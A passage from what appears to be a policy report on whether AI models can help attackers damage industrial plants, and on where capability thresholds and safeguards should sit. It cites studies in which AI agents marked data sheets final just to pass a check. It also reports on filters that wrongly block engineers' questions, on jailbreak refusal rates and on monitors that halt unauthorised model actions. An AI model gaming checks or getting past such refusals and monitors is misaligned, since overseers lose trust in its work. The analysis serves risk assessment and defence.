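of full attacks. A higher rate might mean that it found useful drawings on its way through the office network. A lower one might mean that it lost track of the goal in a long attack, or that defenders noticed the intrusion before it had finished experimenting. Neither separate test would reveal this.

### Compare people with and without a model

Tests of a model working alone may miss how much it helps a person. Biologists have studied this question more extensively than industrial security researchers have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models.

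Access to models produced no significant improvement on the trial's main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The comparison also includes a study of 57 novices doing biology tasks on computers, in which access to models made them about four times as accurate.

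The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices evidently didn't get the models to perform as well as they could. If the same is true of industrial attacks, testing people with a chatbot could understate how dangerous the model would be as an independent agent.

The difference between the laboratory and the computer tasks is also a reason to doubt written tests of industrial knowledge. With a model's help, someone may be able to explain how a compressor fails but still be unable to make one fail at a real plant. The comparison is limited, though, because an attacker works on a plant through software and does not need a biologist's manual skill.

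The most useful participants in a study of industrial attacks would be security testers who know networks but have no engineering training. They would all start with access to the controllers of a simulated plant. Some would work alone, some with an AI model and some with a process engineer. If the model mainly supplies missing engineering knowledge, the testers using it should do nearly as well as those working with an engineer.

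To take invented numbers, suppose testers reach the physical goal 5 per cent of the time alone, 30 per cent with the model and 35 per cent with the engineer. The model then supplies

(30 − 5) / (35 − 5) = 83%

of the improvement that the engineer brings. A second comparison could give process engineers a model to help them break into a network. The two results might be very different, and averaging them would hide which missing skill the model replaces.

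Few people have the right background for such studies, so each participant may need to work both with and without a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people repair software flaws, had each participant solve two problems by hand and two with a model, and assigned the problems so that each was solved both ways. In an industrial version, the plants would have to differ enough that participants could not repeat on the second what had worked on the first.

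Keeping the comparison fair is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the group without AI may come across it in ordinary search results or use a chatbot after hours. They may also share answers with other participants, and bonuses for good results give them a reason to do so. These problems make the groups more alike, so the model looks less helpful than it is. In a long trial, the models may also be obsolete by the time the results appear.

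The operators need testing as well. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people in a simulated control room, in four groups of 23 with different kinds of support. One group had an AI decision-support system. Connecting a similar control room to a PLCBench process would show whether people notice an attack in time, and whether AI helps them more than it helps the attacker.

### Harmless substitutes

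Researchers can test a model on much of the engineering behind such an attack without asking it to attack anything. In a hazard study, for example, engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if the flow were too high or the temperature too low. They list the possible causes, the consequences and the protections. An attacker planning to damage the plant would need to answer many of the same questions.

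AI models can now produce long studies of this kind. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes AI agents that drafted one for an ammonia plant, covering 67 deviations from normal operation and 72 accident scenarios. The agents assigned 104 risk ratings, 59 of them high or very high. No human team had reviewed the study, so these totals show how much the agents wrote, not whether it was right. A reviewer found that equipment data sheets in the same project had been marked final to pass a check when they should have stayed drafts.

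Comparing a model's work with that of experts is more informative. *SAFARI* (2026) makes this comparison using real hazard records from the car industry, and tests models on both describing a hazard and judging how serious it is. But cars are more standardised than chemical plants, and a model that has learned how the industry usually writes its records might score well without being able to calculate what a machine will do.

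Fault diagnosis tests whether a model can reason from readings back to a cause. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) asks a model to identify a fault using data from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The model is given a list of six possible answers, including normal operation, which an attacker would not have. A random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time if all six were equally common. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) looks at whether models find a fault in a simulated appliance and how efficiently they do so. Efficiency matters because each extra test on a real plant is another chance for an attacker to be noticed.

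Other systems also choose a remedy. In *OperAItor* (2026), AI agents diagnose faults in a simulated chemical process by choosing from a catalogue of known faults, then plan how to keep the process running. In one set-up, the system can try a remedy on an exact copy of the simulated plant in its current state. Hardly any attacker has such a copy. The agents in *From Detection to Action* (2026) also plan a recovery. According to the paper's background discussion, the necessary plant knowledge is scattered across many engineering documents, so a test that includes a neat summary of them removes one of the attacker's main difficulties.

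The processes in such tests are often simple too. *ADMITBench* (2026), which checks whether a model's advice to a plant would be acceptable, has so far released only two processes, a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It describes them as limited reference cases and says it only partly captures the effects on operators.

Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model can do everything an attacker has to do. Hazard studies mostly consider faults that happen by chance, while an attacker can cause several at once and choose their order. Diagnosis means finding the cause of an observed effect, whereas an attacker has to find a cause within reach that will produce the effect he wants. He may also have to keep operators from intervening. A high score also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since plant owners want models that are good at preventing accidents.

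A low score is more informative than a high one, at least about planned attacks. A model that can't predict what happens when a cooling pump stops is unlikely to design a sequence of failures that gets past a refinery's protections. It might still break something by trial and error, which hazard studies don't test.

The closest harmless substitute would be a control task like those in PLCBench, but with an innocent goal. For example, a model might have to return four disturbed tanks to unusual but safe levels, using only some of the pumps and without triggering the protections. The physics and the search for the right values would be nearly the same as in an attack, and the model would have little reason to refuse. The task would not measure whether the model knows what breaks a machine, so researchers would need to test that separately, perhaps by asking it to explain past industrial accidents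 from the readings that preceded them.

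## Where should capability thresholds for AI models be drawn?

AI companies and lawmakers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to attack a well-defended network without help. Current thresholds for cyberattacks depend on how well a model breaks into computers or how much harm it might help cause, and none depends on whether a model can predict what a command will do to a pump or a reactor.

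### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working programs that exploit them. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

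Both thresholds measure a model's ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI mentions industrial systems only when explaining why the Critical level matters, as targets an attacker might hack with catastrophic results. A model could reach that level without being able to explain what a relief valve does.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI instead rates a model High if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, so the threshold measures how far the model replaces expertise. An equivalent threshold for industrial plants might be met if a model lets a competent hacker with no engineering training break a chosen machine.

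OpenAI considers the size of the harm earlier, when it decides which capabilities to track. It tracks those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No known attack on an industrial plant has caused harm near that scale. Even NotPetya, usually estimated at $10 billion, did at most a twentieth of that damage. The blackout that Lloyd's modelled would qualify, at $243 billion. OpenAI counts harm from a huge shutdown the same way as harm from huge physical destruction.

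On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

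This is strong evidence about intrusion, but it does not involve a controller or a physical process. The AI Security Institute's results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* add similar evidence for the rating, from a simulated company network.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted stored copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also Critical.

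OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate, so the thresholds may soon change.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other risks in separate documents. The destruction of a refinery would not be severe enough to fall under the policy, but the loss of a continent's power grid might be.

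The policy's threshold for novel weapons is still a useful model for a threshold on process engineering. A system reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic explains this as letting a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A threshold for engineered destruction could apply the same test to the expertise of process engineers, though ordinary process engineers are not scarce, unlike the people Weiss described who also understand control systems and IT security.

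The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber threshold, based on expected harm. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The model could help with intrusion, engineering or both, and the harm could come from shutdowns as well as destruction.

### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both start from the harm a model could cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both, describes that harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

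SB 53 also counts serious injuries. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it fits poorly with cases like the one in Monterrey, where a person directed the model. The law does not distinguish between models skilled mainly at intrusion and those skilled mainly at engineering.

SB 53 does not explicitly separate disruption from destruction, but its reference to damage to or loss of property may do so in practice. The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown cost well over $1 billion, but most of this was lost output, which a court might not consider lost property. In the blackout that Lloyd's modelled, insurers would pay $633 million for 50 damaged generators. On a narrow reading of the law, that damage would not reach the $1 billion limit, although deaths during the blackout might well exceed the limit of 50.

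The "single incident" condition creates another gap. If criminals used a model to cause 1,000 unconnected shutdowns costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single shutdown would come near the limit. It is also unclear whether an attack like the one on the French supermarkets would count as one incident or several hundred.

The EU's Code describes the cyber risk more broadly, and OpenAI's governance framework follows that description closely. The risk is that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by making them easier to begin or more damaging. Better process engineering could do both. But the Code leaves companies to define their own levels of risk, and the upper two of OpenAI's three cyber levels largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, so in practice the broad legal category has become another test of intrusion.

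The chemical risks in the same framework include accidents and the release of dangerous materials, so they could also cover a toxic release. But OpenAI's chemical levels mainly measure help with creating a threat. If a model helped someone release gas already stored at a factory, neither the cyber nor the chemical levels would measure the relevant skill.

The EU's AI Act, in its rules on reporting serious incidents, lists serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure separately from serious harm to property or the environment. But owners can reverse most shutdowns, so most would fall outside the first category, and a reporting rule applies only after the harm has occurred.

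### What each ability would enable

The table compares what two models would add for a user with no engineering training. One model is strong at breaking in and weak at process engineering, and the other is the reverse. The second model can do little until someone gets in, so the last column assumes that the user already has access.

| Outcome | Model strong only at breaking in | Model strong only at process engineering |
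|---|---|---|
| Loss of view | Likely, by locking or erasing the operators' computers | False readings that operators are more likely to believe |
| Loss of control | Likely, by locking or disabling controllers | Little extra |
| Shutdown | Likely, possibly at many sites | A faster stop, or one that takes longer to recover from |
| Product sabotage | Obvious spoilage, or hidden spoilage if the attacker controls all the evidence | A defect that passes independent tests |
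| Equipment destruction | Possible by luck or repeated attempts, but rarely on a chosen machine | A plan for breaking a chosen machine |
| Hazardous release | Possible where only running equipment contains the material | A plan for getting past several layers of protection |

The two models would help different people. A model that is good at breaking into networks would be most useful to someone with few skills, or to a disgruntled engineer who can't hack. Groups that already have access but don't know how to use it would benefit most from a model that is good at process engineering. A state might gain less from this second model than a ransomware gang would, because the state may have its own engineers, while the gang is practiced at breaking in but has no obvious reason to employ any. Such gangs usually want money, and a credible threat to destroy a machine could earn them more than a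 threat to keep it switched off.

### The case for a single threshold on intrusion

Almost every attack on a plant requires access, so a company that makes intrusion harder reduces the risk of all six outcomes. Intrusion is also fairly easy to test, because an exploit either works or fails. Attackers may also have the engineering skills that a model lacks. States already have separate teams for gaining access and for causing disruption or damage, and a criminal group could hire or bribe an engineer.

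These are good reasons to have a threshold on intrusion, but a single threshold is hard to set. Much of the disruption that attackers already cause requires far less capability than the Critical level. An attacker can target a wind farm that still has its factory passwords without finding an unknown flaw in a hardened browser. If the threshold were low enough to cover such attacks, nearly every capable model and some ordinary scripts would exceed it, so it would not help a company decide which models need special treatment.

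OpenAI partly avoids this problem by tracking only harms that attackers could not have caused with the tools of 2021. Those tools were enough to shut down one badly protected waterworks, but perhaps not hundreds at once. The High threshold emphasizes scale, so it is more relevant to disruption than the Critical threshold.

A single threshold can also miss a dangerous model. An equipment manufacturer might train a model on its manuals, fault reports and simulations to help customers run their plants. That model might be so bad at hacking that it never comes near an intrusion threshold, but still be very useful to someone who had bought access to a plant from a criminal. GPT-5.5, which did well on PLCBench but failed on Cooling Tower, is a milder example.

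A filter that looks for exploits will probably ignore a question about how a compressor fails, so the two abilities may need different safeguards. This weakens one possible defense of a single threshold. Its defenders could argue that the strongest models have already crossed it, so their developers must apply the strictest safeguards anyway, but that assumes the same safeguards work for both abilities.

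### The case for separate thresholds

Disruption and destruction should have separate thresholds, because models may already be able to help cause widespread disruption while still being unable to plan the destruction of a well-protected machine. In that case, a single threshold set for disruption would make destruction seem closer than it is, and one set for destruction would miss models that can help shut down plants.

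Thresholds should be based on a model's abilities rather than on the outcomes of attacks, because the same crude attack can stop one plant and damage another. The first threshold would be the ability to break into many reasonably protected networks, which covers most disruption and much of the unplanned damage. The second would be the ability to produce a planned physical effect on a protected process, given access. Under Anthropic's idea of replacing an expert, a model would reach the second threshold when hackers using it did about as well as hackers working with a process engineer.

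This is the better approach in principle, but the engineering threshold depends on tests that don't exist yet. If success on PLCBench were enough, GPT 5.5 would already have crossed the threshold, but that would show little about what the model could do at a refinery.

The lack of tests also makes it difficult to apply thresholds cautiously. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that it has. That worked for Astra, whose results were already close to the Critical level. But without a suitable test of engineered destruction, a company can't rule out this capability in any strong model, so it would have to treat all of them as having crossed the threshold, regardless of their actual capabilities. Companies need at least a rough test before they can use the threshold sensibly.

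Separate thresholds could also lead people to treat disruption as less serious than destruction because models reach the disruption threshold first. But a long shutdown at some companies can cost far more than a few broken compressors, so the order in which models reach the thresholds shouldn't determine how strict the safeguards are at each.

### The case for a threshold on expected harm

Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Basing thresholds on it is attractive because people care about the damage an attack does, not which skill produced it. It also accounts for scale, so a model that helps to halt production at 500 small factories may deserve more concern than one that helps to wreck a single pump.

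The difficulty is measuring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leads to 20 more shutdowns a year at an average cost of $5 million. The added harm is

20 × $5 million = $100 million a year

Suppose the model also raises the yearly chance of a destructive attack costing $50 billion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This adds

(0.001 − 0.0001) × $50 billion = $45 million a year

Disruption is the larger problem on these figures, but if the chance of destruction rises to 1 in 100, the added harm is $495 million and destruction becomes much the bigger of the two. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten.

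More testing would be of limited help. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Those tests would measure how often attacks succeed on the simulated plant, but not how many people would try, which plants they would choose or how governments would respond.

A company also estimates the harm from its own product, and it can lower the estimate by assuming a smaller loss or a less determined attacker. A test of whether a model can escape from a browser leaves less room for such choices. Estimated harm is therefore more useful for deciding how strict the safeguards at a threshold should be than for deciding whether a model has reached it. For instance, if shutdowns account for most of the likely loss, a company should have strict safeguards for models that can cause them,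 even if those models are bad at engineering.

### False reassurance and exaggerated risk

A low score in process engineering doesn't show that a model is unable to disrupt a plant. It is also weak evidence that the model can't do damage where crude interference is enough, such as at a waterworks with weak pipes or a food plant that cools with ammonia. A written test may also underrate a model that can experiment on live equipment. This is especially true of standard equipment, because what the model learns about one supermarket's freezers will often apply to another's.

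Ignoring process knowledge leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating the risk of physical destruction. The Critical rating is a reason to worry seriously about a refinery's network, but an attacker who wanted to make the refinery explode would still need engineering knowledge of the process.

Exaggerating the danger also does harm. A government that believes any strong hacking model can cause a chemical disaster may spend its money on the best-protected refineries and leave small waterworks with default passwords. An AI company that believes the same may refuse to discuss chemical hazards with the people whose job is to prevent them.

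### Safeguards for intrusion

Refusals and filters suit intrusion fairly well, because most people never need a working exploit for an unknown flaw. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

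1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including automated checks on conversations and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. The figure still shows why refusals alone aren't enough. Progress can also reverse, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had to adjust what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after they became less resistant to such tricks.

Defenders sometimes need exploits to test their own systems. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work first, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a town with one part-time computer technician is less likely to join than a large electricity company.

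Many of the best safeguards against disruption don't depend on the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief chance to fix weaknesses, including poor access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery, before strong offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it has an interest in this argument, but the industrial cases support it. Better passwords would have stopped some of the attackers, and backups and manual controls shortened several of the stoppages.

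### Safeguards for process engineering

Filters suit process engineering much less well. An attacker might ask how hot the water in the heated tank would get if the heater stuck on and the interlock failed. The engineer who chooses the relief valve has to ask the same question, as do the people who carry out hazard studies, train operators and investigate accidents.

Legitimate questions of this kind must vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a million questions about how industrial protections fail, and ten come from attackers. A filter that catches 90 per cent of malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate ones would block nine malicious questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or more than 1,000 legitimate questions for each malicious one. The blocked attackers could still look for the answers in a textbook. If the filter also discouraged engineers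 from checking a design, it might cause more accidents than it prevented.

Safety checks may already be disrupting engineers' work. OpenAI warns that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the company's programming interface stops. An engineer who left a model testing shutdown scenarios overnight could find in the morning that it had stopped partway through.

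It makes more sense to watch what a user is trying to do with the knowledge. Searching the internet for other people's controllers is suspicious, as is asking for a change that operators won't see. Safety engineers rarely need to deceive the control room, but security testers sometimes do, so a company could give testers vetted access, as it does for exploits. The model could then still answer anyone's general questions about how machines fail.

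The strictest checks should apply when a model combines both abilities and can send commands to live equipment. OpenAI already runs monitors that stop Astra when it seems to be acting without authorisation, and a similar monitor could stop a model from changing a controller's settings until a person approves. This would help if the model made a mistake or acted on its own, but not if the user was malicious, because they would approve the change themselves. Stopping a malicious user requires approval from the plant, for example through a physical key switch like the ones someone at Petro Rabigh left in the wrong position.
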